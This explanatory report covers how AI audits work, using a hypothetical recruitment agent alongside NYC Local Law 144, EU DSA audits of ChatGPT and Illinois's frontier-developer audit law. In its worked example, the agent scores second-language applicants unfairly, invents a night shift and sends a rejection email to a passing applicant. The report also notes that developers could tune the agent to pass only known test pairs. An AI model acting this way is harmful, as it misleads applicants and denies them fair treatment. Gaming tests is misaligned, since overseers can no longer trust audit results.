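Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can prove. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The first level is the best of current practice, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes it as some outside testing with limited access. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but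 neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. An audit of the recruitment agent doesn't need a numbered level, but the report should state which facts the auditor checked and which it took from the provider.

### Choosing the transcripts

The auditor can't read all 20,000 interviews. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of them and the auditor reads *n* chosen at random, the chance of catching it at least once is:

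Chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 transcripts has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations. If the fault occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the chance is only 26%.

| Transcripts read | Fault in 1% of conversations | Fault in 0.1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
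| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A fault in 0.1% of the agent's interviews would affect 20 people a year, and an auditor who read 300 transcripts would probably miss it. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault, but an auditor could easily miss one as subtle as a score that is 15 points too low.

The auditor doesn't need a sample to find some faults. For example, a search of the logs can list every applicant who scored above the cut-off but was rejected, so the auditor can check all 20,000 records for that fault in minutes. The auditor needs to read the conversations only when the fault lies in the conversation itself.

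The auditor can also sample where the fault is most likely. If 25 second-language applicants wrongly miss the cut-off in a year, as the provider estimates, a random sample of 300 from all interviews has a 31% chance of including at least one of them. Drawing all 300 from the 3,000 second-language interviews raises that chance to about 93%. The sample should also include some of the longest interviews. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* observes that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while some failures emerge only in long conversations, sometimes after hundreds of turns.

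Catching a fault is easier than supporting a claim that faults are rare. If the auditor reads 300 second-language transcripts and finds no wrongful low scores, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If it finds one, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, which is too high to support that claim. Even if the true rate were below 1%, with 25 faults among 3,000 applicants, the auditor would have only a 7% chance of finding none in its sample. It would do better to read every transcript in which a second-language applicant fell below the cut-off. If there were 1,200 of these, and two recruiters each spent 15 minutes on every transcript, the work would take 600 person-hours.

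The auditor has to draw the sample itself, from a complete list. If the provider picks the transcripts or leaves out applicants who complained, the percentages above can't be trusted. Comparing the agent's log with the employer's applicant database would reveal missing interviews. If the employer's rule is to delete transcripts after six months, half of the year's evidence will be gone by the start of the following January, so the auditor should collect its material every quarter.

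### How much testing is enough?

Financial auditors use a simple model to decide how much to test:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious fault would arise if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. The product of the three is the chance that a serious fault gets past both the company's controls and the auditor.

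Suppose the auditor of the recruitment agent defines a serious fault as one that affects at least 1% of conversations. The auditor sets the inherent risk at 80%, because language models often misjudge unusual writing, and the control risk at 50%. To keep the audit risk to 5%, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, which requires a sample of 207 transcripts. The sample size depends heavily on how much the auditor trusts the provider's controls.

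| Auditor's view of the provider's controls | Control risk | Highest detection risk | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work well | 20% | 31% | 116 |
| They work sometimes | 50% | 12.5% | 207 |
| They don't work, or nobody has tested them | 100% | 6.25% | 276 |

If a fault in 0.1% of conversations also counted as serious, the auditor would need about 2,080 transcripts in the middle case instead of 207.

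The model helps auditors put their effort where it matters, but one wrong estimate can make the result badly wrong. An auditor impressed by the provider's neat record of approved changes might have chosen the first row and read 116 transcripts. But the provider's tests could not detect the language fault at all, so the control risk for that fault was really 100%. The audit risk would then have been about 25%, five times what the auditor intended.

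When audit risk is 5%, more than 5% of favourable reports can be wrong. Out of 100 audits like the one in the middle row, 40 would concern an agent with a serious fault, and the auditors would miss the fault in five of them. The other 60 agents have no such fault, so there would be 65 favourable reports, of which five, or about one in 13, would be wrong.

Auditors of AI agents have very little experience on which to base such estimates, whereas accountants have decades. The percentages are best treated as explicit statements of the auditor's assumptions, so that a reader who thinks 20% is too generous can redo the calculation with a different figure.

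### What can the auditor conclude?

Financial auditors choose between four conclusions, which would also work for the claim about second-language applicants:

- **Unqualified.** The evidence supports the claim.
- **Qualified.** The evidence supports the claim except for a stated part, such as one month for which the logs are incomplete.
- **Adverse.** The evidence shows that the claim is false.
- **Disclaimer.** The auditor could not get enough evidence to decide.

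Suppose the two recruiters read all 1,200 transcripts below the cut-off and find that 140 applicants should have passed. That is 4.7% of the 3,000 second-language applicants, against a limit of 1%, so the conclusion is adverse. The failed paired test alone would not have justified that conclusion, because made-up applications can't show how many real people lost an interview. The test does help to explain the result and identify what the provider needs to fix.

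A disclaimer sounds neutral, so a company can use it to avoid scrutiny more easily than any other conclusion. Zhao recommends that auditors name the missing record that would have settled the question, and report a lost log as a failure in itself. The employer can then require that record for the following year.

Whatever its conclusion, the audit report should identify the exact versions tested, the period, the sample, the auditor's access and the subjects left out. Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow subject as approval of the whole system. A sentence such as "We did not examine the agent's security" on the first page would prevent some of these misunderstandings.

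### Who reads the report, and who must act?

Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. The results of an outside audit can also stay private if the contract lets the provider keep the report secret. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. The open letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as privacy and security.

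In the example, the provider's board and the employer would receive the full report, and applicants could read a two-page summary on the employer's website. Neither document helps the 140 applicants unless someone is required to act on the findings.

Miranda Bogen of CDT, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers of frontier companies "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). CDT also points to research that found New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools appears too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

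An agreement that the White House reached with large AI companies in September 2026 has a similar weakness. Desai explains that internal teams are supposed to address the risks auditors find, while an independent committee of the company's board oversees the response. The company then decides whether a finding calls for more tests, a correction or limits on release. This may work at a conscientious company, but at a less conscientious one the audit could do harm, because customers would feel reassured by an examination whose findings the company had ignored.

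A contract can give the recruitment agent's audit more force. It might contain these rules for an adverse conclusion:

| Who | Must do what | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Stop using the automatic cut-off for second-language applicants and have recruiters read their applications | 7 days |
| Provider | Publish a written response to each finding | 30 days |
| Provider | Correct the scoring | 60 days |
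| Auditor | Repeat the paired test and publish the result | 90 days |

If the provider misses a deadline, the employer may end the contract without paying a penalty. Someone also needs to hold the employer to its promise, since it might prefer to keep the convenient cut-off. The auditor could be allowed to tell the regulator if the employer does nothing for 7 days. GovAI similarly recommends clear procedures for escalating problems that embedded evaluators find at frontier companies.

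### When does an audit expire?

The audit report on the recruitment agent might cover version 4.2 of the language model, version 17 of the interview instructions and version 9 of the tool definitions. If the provider changes the instructions every two weeks and the auditor takes six weeks to test and write, the instructions will have changed three times by the time the report appears, and any of those changes could have altered the scores. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

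A change to the model can affect every answer. Even a seemingly trivial change to the instructions, such as adding "reward clear, professional English", can have a large effect. A new tool gives the agent new ways to do damage even if its conversations stay the same. The findings can also go out of date when the software doesn't change, for instance if the employer raises the cut-off from 60 to 70 or starts hiring for jobs that attract many more second-language applicants.

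The provider could freeze the audited version for a year. This keeps the report valid and is easy to check, because the version numbers in the log should match those in the report. But it also delays improvements, including fixes for faults the audit found. The provider can also freeze only what it controls, so if the language model's developer withdraws version 4.2, the provider has to switch to another.

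A more flexible solution is to agree in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| New language model | The paired test, complete test interviews and a new sample of transcripts |
| New interview instructions | The paired test |
| New tool or wider permissions | A review of the permissions, and complete test interviews that use the tool |
| New cut-off | The count of second-language applicants who wrongly fell below it |
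| Serious incident | Every check related to the cause |

Triggers like these give the provider a reason to describe a large change as a small one. Tying them to logged facts, such as a new version number, is safer than relying on a judgement about whether a change is "significant". With 26 changes to the instructions a year, the paired test would have to run automatically to be affordable. The auditor should also keep the 200 pairs secret and replace some of them regularly, or the developers could adjust the agent to pass only those pairs.

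The third option is continuous checking. Software could compare the running versions with the audited ones every night and mark the report out of date when they differ. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine automatic checks of fast-changing parts with reviews after major changes and occasional deep examinations of matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. For embedded evaluators, GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly.

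Continuous checks are only as independent as the people who run them. If the provider operates the software and can switch off an alert, the checks are useful monitoring but not an audit. For them to count as an audit, the auditor would need to control the test set, receive the results directly and be free to withdraw its favourable conclusion mid-year. For the recruitment agent, a sensible combination would probably be a full audit once a year, automatic paired tests after every change and a public notice whenever the report lapses. This would cost more than a single audit, especially for a provider that changes its agent every two weeks.

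## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

Employers and providers can agree to audits by contract, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools used for jobs in the city since July 2023. The law is the best-documented test so far of mandatory AI audits. A council member proposed it in February 2020 and the city enacted it in December 2021, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, did not finalize the detailed rules until April 2023.

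### Who has to do what?

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or people up for promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to an office there. The law covers screening even if a person makes the final decision. But according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a tool without an audit to search a bank of CVs and invite people to apply, because those people are not yet applicants.

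The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's score, ranking or similar output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

The law covers the employer's use of the recruitment agent because, in practice, the agent's score alone decides who gets an interview. The law would not cover the same agent if recruiters combined its score with a CV rating and a reference check, each worth a third.

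An employer that the law covers has three duties:

- It must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias, and may not use the tool if the last audit is more than a year old. DCWP bars auditors who helped to make the tool or have a financial interest in it, but it does not approve or list auditors.
- It must publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. The summary has to stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.
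- It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500, but if the recruitment agent interviewed 8,000 applicants for New York jobs and each counted as a separate one-day violation, the maximum would be $12 million.

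### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women take the recruitment agent's interview for New York jobs, and 400 men and 300 women pass the cut-off, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75.

Men's selection rate = 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%

Women's selection rate = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%

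Women's impact ratio = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The agent's ratio would have reached 0.8 if 20 more women had passed.

For tools that give scores, the auditor instead calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The recruitment agent both scores and selects, so a careful auditor would calculate both rates. Suppose 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is then 48% ÷ 52%, or 0.92, but the same scores give 0.75 at the cut-off. The ratio is lower there because only 35% of applicants pass the cut-off, and in this example the gap between men and women is widest among the high scorers. An employer could try to argue that the agent only gives scores, and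 publish the 0.92.

### Combined groups and very small ones

The auditor has to calculate ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the separate figures.

| Applicants who passed | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Black | 150 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 350 of 1,000 |
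| Total | 350 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 700 of 2,000 |

Men and women pass at the same rate, a ratio of 1.00, and so do white and Black applicants. But white women and Black men pass 30% of the time, while white men and Black women pass 40% of the time, so the ratio for white women and Black men is 0.75.

Combining categories also produces very small groups. DCWP lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of people and their selection or scoring rate. In one of DCWP's examples, with 2,571 applicants, Native American women are the only combined group with an impact ratio below 0.8. The employer selected 7 of the 17 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave that ratio out.

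The exception has a good statistical reason, since selecting one more of those 17 women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But a percentage is a crude way to define a small group. In an audit of 8,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 150, which is large enough to reveal a serious problem. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

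People who don't state their sex or ethnicity are also missing from the ratios. DCWP does not let auditors guess these details from names or other data, so the summary only reports how many people did not provide them. If 3,000 of 8,000 applicants left the question blank, the ratios would describe the other 5,000.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 must publish it but may keep using the agent unchanged. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP passes complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Even a good ratio doesn't protect an employer from a lawsuit, and a published 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers a reason to withhold bad results.

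### What a search of 391 employers found

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were known for their internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

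| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample is not typical of the whole job market, because companies that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. The list also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study, which may have raised the total.

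The study doesn't show whether the 373 employers without a report broke the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is hiding or has posted where nobody can find it. A missing notice doesn't prove a violation either, because employers may send it by email and the students did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

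Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Yet people in the audit industry said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers publish only favourable audits, but their figures are what one would expect if employers did.

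Few companies had published reports even a year later. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a public list of 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which had since removed them.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, judged DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 to be "ineffective".

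DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. It had received "very few", according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, gives the number as two. One reason may be that the city's 311 hotline often didn't pass complaints on. When the Comptroller's staff called it posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

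DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had picked the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits, so its check could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

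In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head at the time had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the rules.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all of the potential violations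 the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stronger enforcement. That seems optimistic when it comes to employers that publish nothing, because DCWP declined the measures most likely to find them.

Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy, set out in the autumn, as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders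 a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. These steps could address the shortage of skills and staff, but they don't change the narrow definition in the 2023 rule.

### What pass rates miss in an interview

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They leave out age, the subject of one of the first American cases about biased hiring software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. The calculations also leave out disability, which would be harder to add. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and a single pass rate for people who are blind, dyslexic or deaf would hide large differences. An auditor would learn more by testing whether someone using a screen reader can complete the recruitment agent's interview.

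The required audits also don't measure differences by accent or dialect. Speech recognition in a voice interview may mishear some accents, but DCWP's rule excludes the output of transcription software. The recruitment agent works in writing, so the equivalent problem is its low scores for people who write in a second language. If those people belong to several ethnic groups, each group's ratio may barely change. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) addresses a closely related problem, chatbots that serve speakers of some dialects less well. Comparing pass rates by sex and ethnicity would not measure that problem directly.

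A conversational agent also chooses its questions. Suppose the recruitment agent asks women about gaps in their careers and men about their achievements, then passes 40% of each group. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the women probably had a less pleasant interview. The auditor could discover the difference in questions only by comparing transcripts, which the law doesn't require.

The scoring rate misses other failures. An applicant who withdraws because the agent invented a night shift may not get a score, in which case the rate leaves him out. The applicant who scored 74 and received a rejection email would count as a success if 74 was above the median, because the rate doesn't include what the agent did with its email tool.

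The rules allow an auditor to check all of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But the law requires only the calculations, and an employer that wants a cheap audit has little reason to pay for more. Some auditors also criticize the required minimum. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software to carry out these audits and found shortcomings in the required data, demographic categories and metrics.

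### Lessons for other laws

The law's most serious weakness is that its definition of a covered tool depends on how much weight an employer gives the score, so two employers can use the same agent and only one of them needs an audit. At a hearing in January 2023, most speakers opposed the definition, according to JD Supra, because a tool's score would rarely outweigh or overrule human judgement. The definition may encourage employers to rely less on software, but outsiders can't verify the weights, and an employer could give the score a third of the weight on paper while its recruiters simply followed it. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, which is closer to the AI Act's focus on intended purpose.

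Employers also decide whether the definition covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. The city could require each employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why it does or doesn't need an audit. An inspector could then check a random sample. Wright and colleagues also recommend a common public repository for audit reports, so that applicants and researchers don't have to search hundreds of websites.

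Enforcement by complaint works badly when people can't see the violation. DCWP asks complainants to give the name and type of the tool, but employers don't have to name it in their notice to applicants. If the employer sends no notice, a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool.

The last problem is that vendors often hold the data, but the law makes employers, not vendors, responsible for obtaining an audit. Employers may share an audit that pools their data, which helps small employers but can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose ten employers use the recruitment agent. At one, 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, for a ratio of 0.60. At the other nine combined, 360 of 900 men and 345 of 900 women pass. The pooled ratio is 0.91, and all ten may publish it. A better rule would require the vendor to supply the data and each employer to publish its own ratio wherever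 it has enough applicants.

Two newer state laws do not require an audit, as Washington Legal Foundation explains. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will require employers to disclose the tool's trade name and allow courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That provision gives employers a reason to test their tools and show the results, which New York's law does not. However, applicants in both states may never see any figures from such tests.

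### The case for the law

No jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before Local Law 144. Within a month of enforcement starting, Wright and colleagues had found 19 public reports, 14 from employers and five from software vendors. The law created a market for auditors and showed lawmakers elsewhere which rules fail in practice.

Wright and colleagues, despite their criticism, think the law has taken useful first steps. They expect it to help most by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

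No one knows whether applicants are better off. An employer that stops using its software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased and whose decisions don't have to be audited. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that employers also be required to report on the alternative to the tool. If the recruiters' ratio for women had been 0.65 before the employer bought the recruitment agent, the agent's 0.75 would be an improvement, though still poor.

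## Required audits of the largest chatbots and model developers

New York City's law covers employers of any size that rely on a hiring tool's score. Other laws require independent audits only of very large companies. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

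### ChatGPT's designation

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. It is the first AI chatbot in this category, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

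The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says that from January 2027 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, must assess its systemic risks every year, reduce them, undergo an independent audit, give researchers access to data and set up an internal compliance function. Systemic risks are risks that a service creates for society at large, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being.

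OpenAI must also assess these risks before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. This duty could be heavier for an AI company than for a social network, because AI models and features change quickly. A new version of the language model can change every answer, but it isn't clear whether it counts as a new function.

Under the data access rules, researchers whom the authorities have vetted can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, are entitled only to data publicly accessible on the service. Vetted access will matter more for ChatGPT than for social networks, because many social media posts are public, while usually only the user sees a chatbot's answers. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch is already using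 vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

### Do the duties cover the chat function?

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search.

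The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, the whole web and returns results in any form. Before the designation, lawyers debated whether this definition covered a service that writes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it did, and the Commission has now taken the same view.

When ChatGPT doesn't search, it answers from what the model learned in training. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that this should also count as search, because a trained model stores and retrieves knowledge much as an index does and meets the same need. This part of the paper's case is weaker, because a model that answers from its training isn't searching any websites, and the DSA counts people as users of a search engine only if they see information that it has indexed.

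Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest instead that the chat function may be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess along with those of its service. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission designated Snapchat in a similar way, for its social network and not its messaging.

The two functions are hard to separate because ChatGPT decides when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together might get an answer from the web one day and from the model's training the next. If only answers that used search counted, an auditor would have to ignore more than half of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI could reduce its duties by having ChatGPT search less often.

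When the owner of a small firm uploads 30 CVs and asks an assistant whom to interview, the assistant rarely needs to search the web. If the chat function counts, OpenAI's yearly assessment should consider whether such rankings discriminate, since discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights. But the assessment would look for patterns across millions of users and would not check this firm's ranking.

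### How a DSA audit works

The company chooses and pays its own auditor. Article 37 of the DSA bars the auditor from selling the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The same firm may not audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and the audit fee may not depend on the result.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor has to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means a high but not absolute one. The company must give it access to data, staff, premises and test environments, and may not interfere with the sample or the report. For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

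- **Positive.** The company complied.
- **Positive with comments.** The company complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative.** The company did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why, which is the equivalent of a disclaimer in a financial audit. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

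The benchmarks are a weak point because the company supplies them and the auditor bases its criteria on them. Suppose a chatbot company measures its protection against bad medical advice by the share of test answers that carry a warning, and sets the benchmark at 95%. An auditor who finds warnings on 96% of answers might object that a warning doesn't make a false answer safe, but could still give a conclusion of "positive with comments".

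The general rules also require the auditor to test compliance directly, including by testing algorithms, if it has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. Otherwise, it must test the company's internal controls but can judge compliance by analysing information. Additional rules apply to the duties on systemic risk.

If the report is not fully positive, the company has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do about the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe any alternative measures. The company must then publish the audit report within three months, according to EUR-Lex.

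ChatGPT's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notified OpenAI of the designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that date. The report is therefore due around the end of 2027 and should be public by spring 2028.

### What the published audits show

Neither of the two completed rounds of DSA audits included an audit of a chatbot. The table combines figures from Compact (2026) and the *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) by KPMG, which itself carries out DSA audits.

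| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 21 |
| Services with at least one negative conclusion | 18 | 19 |
| Share of conclusions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every service failed overall, although auditors reached a negative conclusion on only a small share of the duties, because one negative conclusion is enough to fail. A service with 30 separate duties and a 6% chance of failing each would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. The overall opinion is of little use because it is the same for a company that made a minor reporting error and one that ignored a serious risk to children. Readers need to look at the individual conclusions to tell the two apart.

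KPMG describes the change between the two years as a steady improvement. The percentages can't show whether the platforms corrected their faults or became better at preparing for audits.

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found that the first-round audit reports on 19 services revealed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties. Zornetta concludes that even legally required disclosures are unreliable unless someone verifies them. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* calls the first reports a step forward in accountability.

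The audits were weakest on systemic risk, the area that will probably matter most for ChatGPT. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that auditors in the first round checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a mitigation measure and kept their paperwork in line with the law's formal requirements. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones. A platform could pass these checks even if it left its worst risk out of its assessment.

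Auditors also issued four disclaimers on these duties, all for companies that the Commission was already investigating. As a result, readers got the least information about some of the companies under the most suspicion. Auditors understandably may not want to pre-empt a regulator with stronger powers, but the Commission's rules treat outside signs of trouble as a reason to gather more evidence.

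The reports are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts, and found that the audit reports documented compliance with this narrow duty in very different ways. Financial auditors have standards that developed over decades, as Zornetta points out, but platform auditors had to start without any. Because the risks range from illegal content to effects on elections, Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss the advantages and drawbacks of various quantitative and qualitative methods.

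Auditors can reply that they did more than read documents. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, they tested most duties by checking results directly, either alone or alongside tests of the company's controls. Both accounts may be accurate, because an auditor can easily check whether a platform published a report on time but has no agreed way to measure whether the platform has done enough to protect public debate.

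DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the audit reports but also finds it useful that some of them disclose the platforms' own benchmarks. Regulators and researchers can now see these benchmarks and argue that a particular one is too low.

### Illinois's audit of developers

California lawmakers tried to require audits of AI developers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, Lawfare reports. A draft of its successor, SB 53, still had a section on independent audits in August 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law did not. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the first American law to require such audits.

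The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The recruitment agent's provider is far too small to qualify, but the developer of the agent's language model may well be covered.

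The audit covers the main duties of these developers:

- They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It has to describe, among other things, how they decide that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what they do about it, and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.
- They must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model.
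- They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their framework.

The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. The Act limits the audit to one of its sections, which excludes the separate duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistle-blowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

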